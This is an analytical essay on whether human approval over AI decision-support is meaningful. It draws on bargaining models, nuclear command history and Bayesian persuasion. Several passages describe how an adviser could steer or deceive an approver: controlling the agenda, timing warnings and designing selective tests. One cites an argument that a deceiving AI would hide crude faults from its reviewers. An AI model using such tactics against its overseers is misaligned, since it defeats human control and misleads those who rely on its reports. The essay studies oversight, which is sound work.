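# Whether a human veto means anything over recommendations humans cannot evaluate

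## What a veto is, and what it means to be unable to evaluate a recommendation

A human has a veto over an AI system when the system recommends an action and a person can stop it. Governments and companies offer this veto as a safeguard when AI systems advise on grave matters, such as whom to attack or which patient to treat first. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave a typical assurance in March 2026, during the war with Iran. He said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools can do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Six months later, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The doubt is greatest when the system is better than the person at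 the task it advises on and also prepares the options and the evidence. Leaders faced a version of this problem long before AI, above all in deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

Suppose an official is responsible for a national power grid. At two in the morning, software recommends that she cut off the northern region within twenty minutes because intruders have reached the control systems there. Her screen shows a one-page summary of the evidence, written by the same software, and two buttons, approve and refuse. She is a good engineer, but she has never seen an attack like this, and neither has anyone she could call.

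### The veto, the default and the agenda

She has a veto, the power to stop a recommended action without the power to write the alternatives. The software is a decision-support system, which assesses a situation or proposes actions for a human to accept or reject. She is a human in the loop because nothing happens until she authorises it.

If she refuses, the region stays connected and whatever is in the control systems stays there too. The worth of her veto depends heavily on how bad this default outcome is. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) sets out the standard model, in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Its main case is Congress and the US president, but it also lists a subordinate who brings a superior an alternative to current policy. Suppose all possible policies lie on a line, with the default at 0, and the veto holder wants 4 while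 the proposer wants 10. The veto holder accepts anything at least as close to 4 as the default is, from 0 to 8, so the proposer offers 8. The veto has moved the outcome from 10 to 8, but its holder is still as far from what she wants as if she had refused. If the default is −2 instead, she will accept anything up to 10, so the proposer gets 10 and the veto changes nothing, even though her legal power is the same.

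Refusal is rare in this model because a proposer who knows what the veto holder will accept never makes an offer that the holder would refuse. Cameron and McCarty therefore warn against assuming that a veto is weak because its holder never uses it. Sending the offer back and asking for another doesn't help the holder either, because many rounds of offers lead to the same outcome as one, as long as both sides know each other's preferences.

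An organisation can make approval even more likely by requiring workers to justify refusing a recommendation but not accepting one. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of people who work with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management, found settings in which management expected workers to follow the system's output and justify any departure from it. One worker described a person who came in weekly to check that staff were following the system properly.

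The veto holder in the bargaining model fully understands every offer. She is at a disadvantage only because somebody else writes the offers. This is agenda control, the power to choose which options, evidence and framing reach the person who decides. In the grid case, the software has that power. It shows the official the option of cutting off the region, but not the plan to isolate three substations instead. The evidence she reads is a summary of what the software ranked as relevant. The software also supplies the framing, and could describe the same action as "six hours without power for two million people" or as "protection for nine million".

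The party that proposes an option may also control the evidence about it. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who also designs the test whose result the veto holder sees. The proposer does best either by providing no information or by running a test with two possible results. When it expects the veto holder's interests to differ enough from its own, it reveals some of the information, and being able to persuade then leaves it better off and increases its agenda power, without its having to say anything false.

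Military software already produces both the commander's evidence and the commander's options through one process. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes decision-support systems that fuse intelligence, nominate targets and rank them. The same thing can happen in a laboratory. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that an actor without any right of final approval can shape a decision by controlling which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives are presented.

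### Time, access and knowledge

A person may be unable to evaluate a recommendation because she has too little time, cannot see the underlying data, or would not know how to interpret it if she could. These reasons should be distinguished because their remedies differ.

The simplest reason a person may be unable to evaluate a recommendation is lack of time. The Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). That is about one every seventeen seconds, day and night, though many people share the work. The journalist Katrina Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up. He could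 also see little of why the software had flagged them. But a trained targeter knows how to compare an image with other intelligence, and could presumably do much of that work with an hour for each target.

People may be unable to evaluate a recommendation because they lack access to the system that produced it. One example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but encountered non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions. Statisticians had the skills to examine the model, but they needed access to the files and the freedom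 to discuss what they found.

Neither remedy helps a person who lacks the knowledge to evaluate the recommendation. Chess shows this clearly because it has no hidden data. A grandmaster can see the whole board and spend a weekend studying a modern chess program's move, and still may be unable to tell whether it is better than the one a strong human would have played. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same difficulty in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which EDPS quotes at length. A firm installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure that it is working. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Bainbridge was writing about checks in real time, so speed was part of the operator's difficulty, but slowing the plant down would not have removed the rest.

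People who cannot evaluate a recommendation can usually ask someone who can, as a minister who cannot read a brain scan can ask a radiologist. A system that outperforms every human specialist removes this option, because no person knows better. The grid official would still be unable to evaluate the recommendation even if she had a week and every log file. This inability comes in degrees. She may be able to confirm that the logins in the summary took place, or that it gives the right locations for the substations it names, but still be unable to judge whether cutting off the region is the right response.

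Being unable to evaluate a recommendation is different from being unable to refuse it, and real offices often have both problems. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the control to do so. A working refuse button provides only the control. Zheng and colleagues argue that approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation in practice.

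### Formal and real authority

Superiors in firms have long approved proposals they cannot judge. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical at the start. Each can spend effort to learn what every project would yield. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α (0 < α ≤ 1) measures how far his choice also serves her.

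The superior may overrule her subordinate, but at least one of the other projects is bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Doing nothing is worth zero and his proposal is worth more, so she signs. The better-informed subordinate has in effect made the decision, although her signature is still required.

Before subtracting the cost of effort, her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If the subordinate always knows the payoffs, as a superhuman adviser nearly would, e is 1 and the expression becomes αB + E(1 − α)B. She would get the first term by approving every recommendation unread. Her authority adds only the second term, which is her chance of learning the payoffs herself multiplied by what she would lose on average by accepting the adviser's favourite. With B at 100, α at 0.7 and E at 0.2, approving everything unread brings her 70 and the right to overrule adds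 6. If no amount of effort would inform her, E is zero and her authority adds nothing, however much their interests differ.

In the model, the superior also puts less effort into learning the payoffs when the subordinate is more likely to know them and when his interests are closer to hers. Overload and urgency also reduce her effort. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved, and then have to approve the annual report for lack of time. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's also benefits from withholding information that would make her own investigation easier. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans find that an organisation that wants its people to work at understanding a decision is more likely to leave the decision with them, and to invest less in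 the AI's reliability.

The parallel with the grid official is imperfect, and one of the differences makes her position worse. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, once informed, can replace the subordinate's project with her own, whereas the official can only refuse. If every proposal were better than doing nothing, the power to refuse would never be worth using, even by someone who knew everything.

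A footnote in the same paper, however, describes how even an uninformed superior can use her authority. If some proposals would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate shows that his project is not one of them. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify immediately. She cannot verify soft information, so it amounts to a bare suggestion. Much of what a superhuman system could report would be soft for a person who lacks the knowledge to judge it, though perhaps not all.

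Aghion and Tirole's superior rubber-stamps recommendations, meaning she approves them without a review that could have led her to refuse. In her case this is rational. People may also rubber-stamp out of automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the stakes warrant. Psychologists have measured this tendency in experiments. Epistemic deference, which is adopting another's judgement because it is more reliable than one's own, looks the same from outside. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody but frequently followed the score, according to the EDPS. That alone does not show whether they were biased or sensibly deferential.

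A better measure is discrimination, the ability to veto bad recommendations more often than good ones. An official who vetoes a random tenth of recommendations will stop some disasters, but she will block good actions at the same rate, so her discrimination is zero. Researchers in scalable oversight hope to raise discrimination by developing ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. For example, a second system can criticise the first one's answer.

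### Four positions

Views of the veto fall into four groups. Some hold that it is empty, because whoever knows more and controls the agenda has already made the decision, and the veto only shifts the blame to the person who signs. Others hold that the person should follow the system because it judges better, so overriding it will make things worse on average. A third group values the power to refuse even without understanding, because an action is safer and more legitimate if a person can still stop it. Finally, some researchers expect rival AI systems to expose one another's errors well enough for a person to tell which recommendations to veto.

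Two questions of fact divide them. The first is whether checking a recommendation is easier than producing it. If it is much easier, a person can sometimes check a recommendation she could never have produced, E stays above zero even against a superhuman adviser, and there is some basis for the hope placed in rival systems. The second is how often human reviewers catch errors in practice. If they refuse good recommendations about as often as bad ones, the case for following the better judge is stronger, at least where the system's interests are close to the person's own. Both answers matter least to those who value refusal for its legitimacy.

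## What a president decides when others prepare the nuclear options

An American president formally has far more than a veto over nuclear weapons. Only the president can order their use, nobody can overrule the order, and in calm times the White House can ask the military for any plan it wants. But if missiles appeared to be on their way, the president would have a few minutes to respond to a warning she could not check, and would have to choose among options that officers had written beforehand. She could pick one or refuse them all, which comes close to a veto.

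*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) sets out the president's decision minute by minute. Bruce Blair sat at a missile launch console in Montana in the 1970s and later persistently criticized launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. His timetable assumes that Russia fires only land-based missiles, which take about thirty minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines on their usual patrols would take about half as long.

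### From the first signal to the order

Within a minute of a Russian launch, American satellites detect the heat of the missiles' exhaust. They send the data to warning teams at the Pentagon, at Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks. By minute four, the teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and start connecting her with her advisers. She receives the teams' rating without having seen the satellite data behind it.

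At about minute nine, the president hears the options. A one-star general at the Pentagon's command centre, or a colonel standing in for him, has one minute to describe the attack, explain the possible responses and their consequences, and recommend a response. The consequences he describes are chiefly the number of Russian civilians each response would kill. A military aide shows the president cards with the basic details of each option. The head of Strategic Command or a deputy tells her which forces would take part and which would stay in reserve.

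The president could ask questions about all of this, but she could not test the answers. For example, Blair writes that during the Cold War, a president who ordered a major strike meant to avoid Soviet cities would have destroyed all the large ones anyway, because the target plans were badly designed. In an earlier book review, *MAD Fiction*, Blair (2014) explains that planners had quietly assigned large numbers of weapons to targets in the cities' immediate suburbs. The briefing would have been wrong on the point a president was most likely to care about, and she would have had no way to discover this in the time she had.

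Her best check comes between minutes ten and fifteen, when radars on the ground should pick up the missiles in mid-flight. Radar and infra-red sensors work on different physical principles, so one fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Warning teams need two independent sources of this kind before they treat an attack as real, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses. On Blair's timetable, however, the president has already heard the options and a recommendation by the time the radars report. She can wait for them, but waiting uses up some of the roughly six minutes she has to decide.

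The president can also consult up to a dozen senior people by phone, including the vice president and the defence secretary, if officers reach them in time. Officers sometimes fail to do so even in exercises. Blair says that these advisers only listen unless the president asks for their views, so a president who wanted to hear dissent would have to think to ask for it.

By about minute 17, the president names an option. The command centre then asks her to prove her identity with a code, turns her choice into an order about half the length of a tweet and sends it to the crews. They check the order against their own codes, and the first land-based missiles launch at about minute 22. These checks are a strict test of whether the order came from the president, but nobody at this stage checks whether the attack was real or the response sensible.

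Ronald Reagan was appalled at having only six minutes to decide, and Barack Obama thought it crazy to make a president decide so fast on incomplete information. Haste can also worsen the president's own judgment. According to a retired general who stood next to him, Jimmy Carter once reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike in an exercise and ordered a massive counter-attack, which would have almost guaranteed an all-out Soviet reply.

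### Who writes the options

The president's cards summarise war plans that military staffs wrote long before. Richard Nixon first heard what the plans contained at a Pentagon briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. A colonel on the Joint Staff had written the briefing, and a military targeting staff had written the plan it described. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) includes the declassified text of the briefing and related documents.

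The planners had divided their targets into three tasks:

- Alpha covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, together with the top political and military control centres.
- Bravo covered conventional forces outside cities.
- Charlie covered nuclear forces inside cities and 70% of urban industry.

They built these tasks into five attack options, three for striking first and two for retaliating. In 1971 the smallest would have used about 3,200 nuclear weapons and the largest about 4,200. A president could also hold back the weapons aimed at particular countries, or at the command centres in Moscow and Beijing if he wanted to leave someone to negotiate with.

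Nixon was briefed on the nuclear war plan with a black, tabbed "decisions handbook" open in front of him. At the end of the briefing, which Hoffman quotes in *Four Minutes to Armageddon*, the officer assured him that the plan was flexible and the procedures for carrying it out were straightforward, but said that choosing among the responses was complex. In a slow crisis the president could rule some of them out early, but in a sudden one he might have to consider them all in "no more than a very few minutes".

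Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, thought the options useless for any crisis they were likely to face, because no enemy would believe a threat to fire thousands of weapons. Kissinger asked for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in a report that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger scrawled "What does this mean?" on the memo that came with the report. Nixon did not sign a directive ordering limited options until early 1974, five years after the briefing, and Burr describes the Pentagon's effort to produce them as "not altogether successful".

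This is a striking case of agenda control because the president had nearly every advantage that a veto holder usually lacks. He knew which options were missing, had authority over everyone who prepared the list, and had years to get them added. Not all of the delay was due to obstruction. A Pentagon study done at Kissinger's request found that the command centres could execute a prepared attack well but could not survive and function through a limited nuclear war. Some options were missing because nobody had built the equipment they required, and a president in a crisis cannot create those options by rejecting the others.

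Even the general who would have advised the president had spent most of his career without access to the whole nuclear plan. Lee Butler took command of the US strategic nuclear forces in January 1991, after almost thirty years as an officer, and writes in *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace* that he had never had full access before that day. This was despite having held posts in Washington with responsibility for the policy behind the plan. He decided to examine every one of the plan's 12,500 targets. In a March 1999 speech published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he doubted that anyone had done this before, since different groups looked after different sections. He also discovered that the planners measured an attack's effects by blast alone and left out fire and radiation.

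Within three months Butler was convinced the plan was grotesque, and by the time he retired in 1994 the number of targets had fallen to 3,000. He had been ignorant earlier because he lacked access. Once he had the files and time to read them, he could judge the plan well enough to cut it by three-quarters.

A president could shape the options before a crisis. Chambers and colleagues propose a handbook for conflicts with each nuclear-armed adversary, which would record what information the president wants and which kinds of response she would or would not consider. Planners would then work from her criteria. The difficulty is getting senior people to pay attention to the process. Chambers and colleagues found that most of those likely to take part in a nuclear decision have had very little exposure to it, and they suggest an annual exercise for them.

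### Whether the procedure presses for launch

For three years, Butler also practised giving the recommendation in a monthly exercise called a missile threat conference. It could begin at any hour, so he had to be able to answer a telephone within three rings. A stand-in for the president would tell him that the country was under nuclear attack and ask how he recommended responding. The scenario almost always grew from one incoming warhead to several, then dozens, hundreds and finally thousands. Butler said the president would have had at most twelve minutes to decide, compared with Blair's six.

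*Cold War's End Leaves Danger of Nuclear War*, Scheer's newspaper column based on an interview with Butler, reports that the phrase "Use them or lose them" would run through Butler's mind during these calls. He described having to recommend the death of tens of millions of people. Exercises in which the attack is nearly always real and enormous give participants little practice at advising a president to wait.

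Butler went further in an interview with the writer Jonathan Schell, published in 1998. He said official policy was to be able to absorb the first wave of an attack and then respond, but the people who ran the forces never accepted this and built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair, who quotes the interview, says planners made early launch so essential to destroying the most important Soviet targets that a president had no real ability to wait and see. The president would still have had the legal right to wait, but the plan depended on launching early.

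Chambers and colleagues reject this picture, at least for the present system. They interviewed 33 specialists, held a workshop and ran two table-top exercises. They write that a president "always has the option not to employ nuclear weapons" and can keep gathering information instead, so a launch is not the default outcome. They think a president would rarely lose much by waiting. If Russia aimed at a small number of missile silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other land-based missiles, as well as bombers and submarines. In their view, only a massive attack with a good chance of disarming the country would create strong pressure to fire at once, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

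Defenders of the ability to launch quickly point to its effect on an enemy. A Russian leader who knew that American missiles might leave their silos before his own arrived could not count on destroying them. He would also have to reckon with a president who had only minutes to think and might reply with hundreds of weapons. Officials have long made similar arguments. Under a Reagan directive posted by the National Security Archive (2019), the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response.

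Blair objects that this treats the danger of a rushed and disastrous decision as an advantage. He has a point, since the threat works partly because the enemy fears that the president will not stop to reflect. But Chambers and colleagues also want the president to be able to reflect. They recommend that the emergency conference not "pressure the president to make a decision" or encourage nuclear use. They report that its scripts have become "more conversational and less interrogative" in recent years, and that training focuses less on an all-out attack. If so, the military has corrected some of what Butler complained about, which suggests that his complaint was fair when he made it.

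Distinguishing formal from real authority resolves some of the disagreement. Chambers and colleagues are plainly right that a president may refuse, and Butler never denied it. He was describing who had effective control over the outcome. They still dispute how much a president would risk by refusing. Blair argues that submarines might survive an attack for months while the network needed to give them orders collapsed within minutes or hours, so a president who waited might lose the chance to respond. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the network needs heavy investment but are more confident in it.

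No president has faced the decision, so neither side can point to one who refused or one who felt unable to. Blair campaigned against launch on warning for decades, while Chambers and colleagues drew mainly on current and former officials from the bodies that run the system, and say further work should include more former senior political leaders. Blair reports that people who play the president in exercises still complain that the procedure "jams" them into deciding too early. This evidence is weak, but it comes from people placed in the president's position.

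### How people recognised false alarms

A president would find it easiest to refuse a recommendation to launch if they knew that the warning was false. According to Chambers and colleagues, staff have recognized every past false missile warning as false before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the best-known cases, from 1979, 1980 and 1983, staff knew things that their displays did not show.

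On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because a test scenario had accidentally entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that the alarm was false, because the sensors there had detected no missiles. The scenario had entered downstream of the sensors, so it could not affect what they recorded.

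In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another apparent attack. Duty officers grew suspicious because the number of missiles on the screens changed erratically and differed between command posts. The sensors again showed nothing. As in 1979, people could find the error by checking the sensors instead of relying on the display, without knowing anything about Soviet intentions.

The third case, a Soviet one, was harder because the raw data would have supported the false alarm. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a satellite warning centre near Moscow, received reports that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov later told interviewers that he did not believe the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite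 system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He relied on background knowledge, with some support from an independent sensor, and reported the alarm as false without being certain.

In each case the person who stopped the alarm had either a telephone line to a radar station or a sense of what a real attack would look like, neither of which would have appeared on a president's cards. Background knowledge also has to reach the right person. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian rocket for an American submarine missile and woke President Boris Yeltsin. Scheer notes that one branch of the Russian military knew about the launch in advance but failed to tell another. Yeltsin's staff corrected the mistake before his time to decide ran out.

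Background knowledge can mislead as well. American analysts consider the international situation when they judge whether a warning is accurate. This helps them dismiss a false warning in a quiet year, but it could make one more convincing during a confrontation because, as Blair points out, leaders who expect an attack are inclined to believe an alarm.

Checking also takes time that the procedure may not allow. Blair says that in the two most frightening American episodes, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm when the rules allowed three, and their superiors fired them on the spot. The crews were right to cancel it, but a crew that knew about the firings would have had a reason to report its confidence on time even if it had not finished checking.

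### What governments have promised

Governments now promise that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons however AI is used, but their promises cover different parts of the process Blair describes. The table takes its wordings from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Commitment | What humans must control | Does it reach evidence prepared by AI? |
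|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| US report to the treaty review conference, May 2026 | "informing and executing" the president's decisions, "in all cases" | Yes |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | No |
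| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not expressly |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" and the weapons systems | Not expressly |
| Russia's report to the same conference, 2026 | human judgement to play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

Britain and France joined the United States in an August 2022 paper that also covers both informing and executing nuclear decisions. Pakistan has endorsed a 2024 international document with the same wording.

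Suppose software reads the satellite data, grades the warning, writes the options and recommends one. The president approves it, and an officer sends the order. A human would have made the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi agreed, and humans would have carried it out, as section 1638 requires. Neither text covers the steps before the president's decision. The American formula does, because the software informed that decision.

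It is much less clear what the formula would require. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons that need a person to select and authorise specific targets. There is no agreed equivalent for writing a threat assessment. An officer who read the software's assessment aloud to the president might count as the human in the loop for informing her, even if he could not tell whether it was right. The 2026 American wording may be slightly easier to satisfy than the 2022 wording, because the United States now promises a human for informing and executing as a whole rather than for every critical action.

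The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. Russia has opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

### What would change with an AI adviser

Little is public about how much AI already helps prepare nuclear warnings and options. The Arms Control Association says only that militaries are bringing AI into all their operations, "including potentially" nuclear command. The Pentagon did approve the requirements for a less ambitious decision-support tool in early 2018 and put the Air Force in charge of developing it. Chambers and colleagues report that in the most urgent situations a president would still learn about an attack by voice or video call,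 without the visual aids that leaders have for a hurricane.

The tool is meant to show a president the situation, not to choose for her. Its data must be reliable and up to date, and it must suit the person using it. It must also be detailed enough to reflect a complicated crisis and simple enough to guide a choice, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Today a human briefer with one minute to speak makes that decision. If software took over the job, it would have a good deal of control over what the president considers, even if nobody had asked it for a recommendation.

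Warning teams take up to four minutes to report their confidence, and the president may not hear the options until minute nine. Software that did this work in seconds could give her several more minutes to think. But it could not make the radars detect the missiles any sooner, so she would get the recommendation while still waiting for radar data, the best evidence against a false alarm. If the software also merged satellite and radar data into a single level of confidence, she might not notice when the two disagreed.

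Much of the nuclear experience would apply directly to an adviser that was better than any human at preparing options. Nixon had difficulty getting new options because he depended on others to write them, and that dependence would remain however well they were written. Strict checks on who gave an order would still not show whether the order was wise. A case like that of the Soviet suburbs would be harder to detect if the planner were more capable than anyone reviewing its plans.

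But nuclear staffs include many people who disagree. In the autumn of 1979, William Odom of the White House national security staff wrote a memo, since published by the National Security Archive, arguing that the option to launch under attack should be cancelled. He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missile fields were under attack, and that American missiles launched in reply would hit empty Soviet silos. The administration kept the option, but a president who read the memo would have learned that an informed person doubted the system, even if she could not judge who was right. When a single adviser writes everything she reads, she learns of such doubts only if the adviser reports its own.

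Human staffs can also act on their disagreement. Before the Middle East crisis of October 1973, Blair writes, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger told the Pentagon to contact him or Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from Nixon. Schlesinger had no formal role in authorising a launch, so this was hardly a proper safeguard, and officials who can quietly block a reckless order can also block a sound one. But his instruction shows that carrying out a plan could take more than the president's approval. People at the radar sites and launch consoles might also have objected, and automating their jobs would remove that possibility.

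Nuclear planners are also no cleverer, as a group, than the people who might review their work, so Butler could find the faults in the war plan once he had the files. If the planner had been better at planning than every general, Butler could still have found a crude omission, such as ignoring fire damage, but he might not have been able to tell whether a surprising choice of target was a mistake.

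## The case that such a veto is empty

Those who call the veto empty argue that if a system is more capable than any human, nobody could review its plans the way General Butler reviewed the nuclear war plan. They also argue that whoever prepares the proposals can get most of what they want past a veto anyway, and that signing a plan without understanding it does harm of its own.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made part of this case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was answering the common reassurance that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they made. But they might not do so before it finished its task, so their criticism could be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly can hit a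 wall even if the brakes work.

Wiener saw a problem of information as well as speed, so a slower machine would not be enough. People may be able to prevent a disaster but lack any information that would lead them to consider doing so. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. His other example is a factory set to produce as many bottles as possible. The owner could halt it on any morning, but by the time he learns that he should have, six months of unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him.

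Wiener also thought that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. Aghion and Tirole modelled this gap between formal and real authority almost four decades later. As a remedy, Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

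### Plans whose effects nobody can trace

Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, considered what happens when it does not. In a 2022 list of his reasons, he imagined asking an AI system for a plan big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, which no group of people now knows how to do. Three items on the list concern whether a person could check the plan before approving it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

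1. People would ask for such a plan only if they could not produce one as good themselves.
2. The system can produce it because it knows things about the world that they do not, and searches options that they would never consider.
3. What the plan does depends on how the world responds to it, and nobody can predict that response without the knowledge that went into the plan.
4. So a person cannot tell from reading the plan whether its effects would be good.

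Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who studies a complete and accurate design for an air conditioner. They still might not understand why the air would come out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew then. He concludes that if a person can trace all the effects of a system's plans, the system must be weaker than humans in that field. If he is right, a person could safely approve only plans that were not worth asking for.

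Much depends on the second step. A system may also outdo people by searching for longer, without knowing more than they do. A computer might need a week to find a good railway timetable, but a clerk could check in an afternoon that no two trains use the same platform at once. Many researchers reply to Yudkowsky that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Grave decisions probably include some where the system knows more than people and some where it has only searched for longer.

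The conclusion is also limited, because an approver who cannot confirm that a plan is good may still recognise some bad ones. The grid official can refuse a plan with a fault as crude as cutting power to every hospital in the region. Yudkowsky answers that a system capable of deceiving people can choose what they see, so it would leave such faults out. This is persuasive for a system that is trying to deceive, but much less so for one that makes honest mistakes.

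### What a preparer can get past a veto

The bargaining model described earlier, in which even a veto holder who understands every offer may gain little, goes back to Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They modeled local budgets, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a level of spending and voters either accept it or get an amount the law sets.

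Suppose that on a line from 0 to 10, the approver wants 5 and the preparer, who writes the proposals, wants 10. The preparer proposes the highest number the approver would still accept over the default, so it gets 6 if the default is 4 and 9 if the default is 1.

School districts in Oregon showed how arbitrary a default can be. Each district could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending and increased by 6% a year. Where that base was small, voters who rejected a budget could leave their schools with almost no money, and in many districts with none. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more than similar ones with a generous base, because their voters would accept a large budget rather than leave schools with so little.

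The model also has a result that they call seemingly perverse. Voters can be better off if the official may impose some of the tax without asking them. In the example with a default of 1, suppose the preparer gains the right to impose 4 without the approver's consent. She can no longer refuse anything up to 4, but her default rises to 4 and the outcome falls from 9 to 6, which is better for her. For the grid official, this suggests that a tolerable fallback, such as isolating a few substations automatically when she refuses, could protect her more than a broader right to refuse.

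The model favors the approver by assuming that the preparer cannot change the default. An adviser that controls when a warning arrives can change the default. If the software alerts the grid official at midnight, she has time to refuse its first proposal and ask for another, but if it alerts her with twenty minutes left, refusing means leaving the intruders in the control systems.

Romer and Rosenthal also assume that everyone knows where each proposal lies. If the approver cannot tell 6 from 10, a preparer facing a default of 4 can propose 10 and describe it as 6. An approver who suspects this can refuse everything and stay at 4, one point from the 5 she wants. If the default is 1, refusing leaves her four points away, which is only slightly better than the five points she risks by accepting.

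### A truthful test that leaves the approver no better off

A preparer can also win approval for bad plans without describing anything falsely. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full outcome to the judge, who knows that he wants a conviction. He can still raise his chances considerably by choosing how to investigate.

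Their numbers also apply to an official who approves plans. Suppose 30% of the plans she receives are good and the rest are bad. She approves a plan only if it is at least 50% likely to be good, which is the right threshold if approving a bad plan is as harmful as refusing a good one. She would refuse every plan if she had no further evidence, but a perfect test would let her approve the 30 good plans in every hundred.

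The preparer wants as many approvals as possible, so it chooses a test that every good plan passes and that bad plans pass three times in seven. Out of 100 plans, the results are:

| | Pass the test: she approves | Fail the test: she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 good plans | 30 | 0 |
| 70 bad plans | 30 | 40 |

Half of the plans that pass are good, which just meets her threshold, so she approves 60 of the 100. She is right about the 30 good plans she approves and the 40 bad plans she refuses, 70 in all. She would also have been right 70 times if she had refused everything without looking, so she has gained nothing from the test. The preparer has won twice as many approvals as a perfect test would have given it. Even if she knows exactly how the test works and why the preparer chose it, she has no better response.

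The test has to pass exactly this many bad plans. If it passed fewer, the approver would be more confident than she needed to be to approve a plan, and the preparer would lose approvals unnecessarily. If it passed more, a pass would no longer convince her.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the preparer could replace any such test with just a recommendation that the approver always follows, and do equally well. An official who follows every recommendation on her screen may therefore be reasoning perfectly. If most plans were good, say 70%, she would approve every plan without evidence, including the 30 bad ones in every hundred, so the preparer would do best to provide no evidence.

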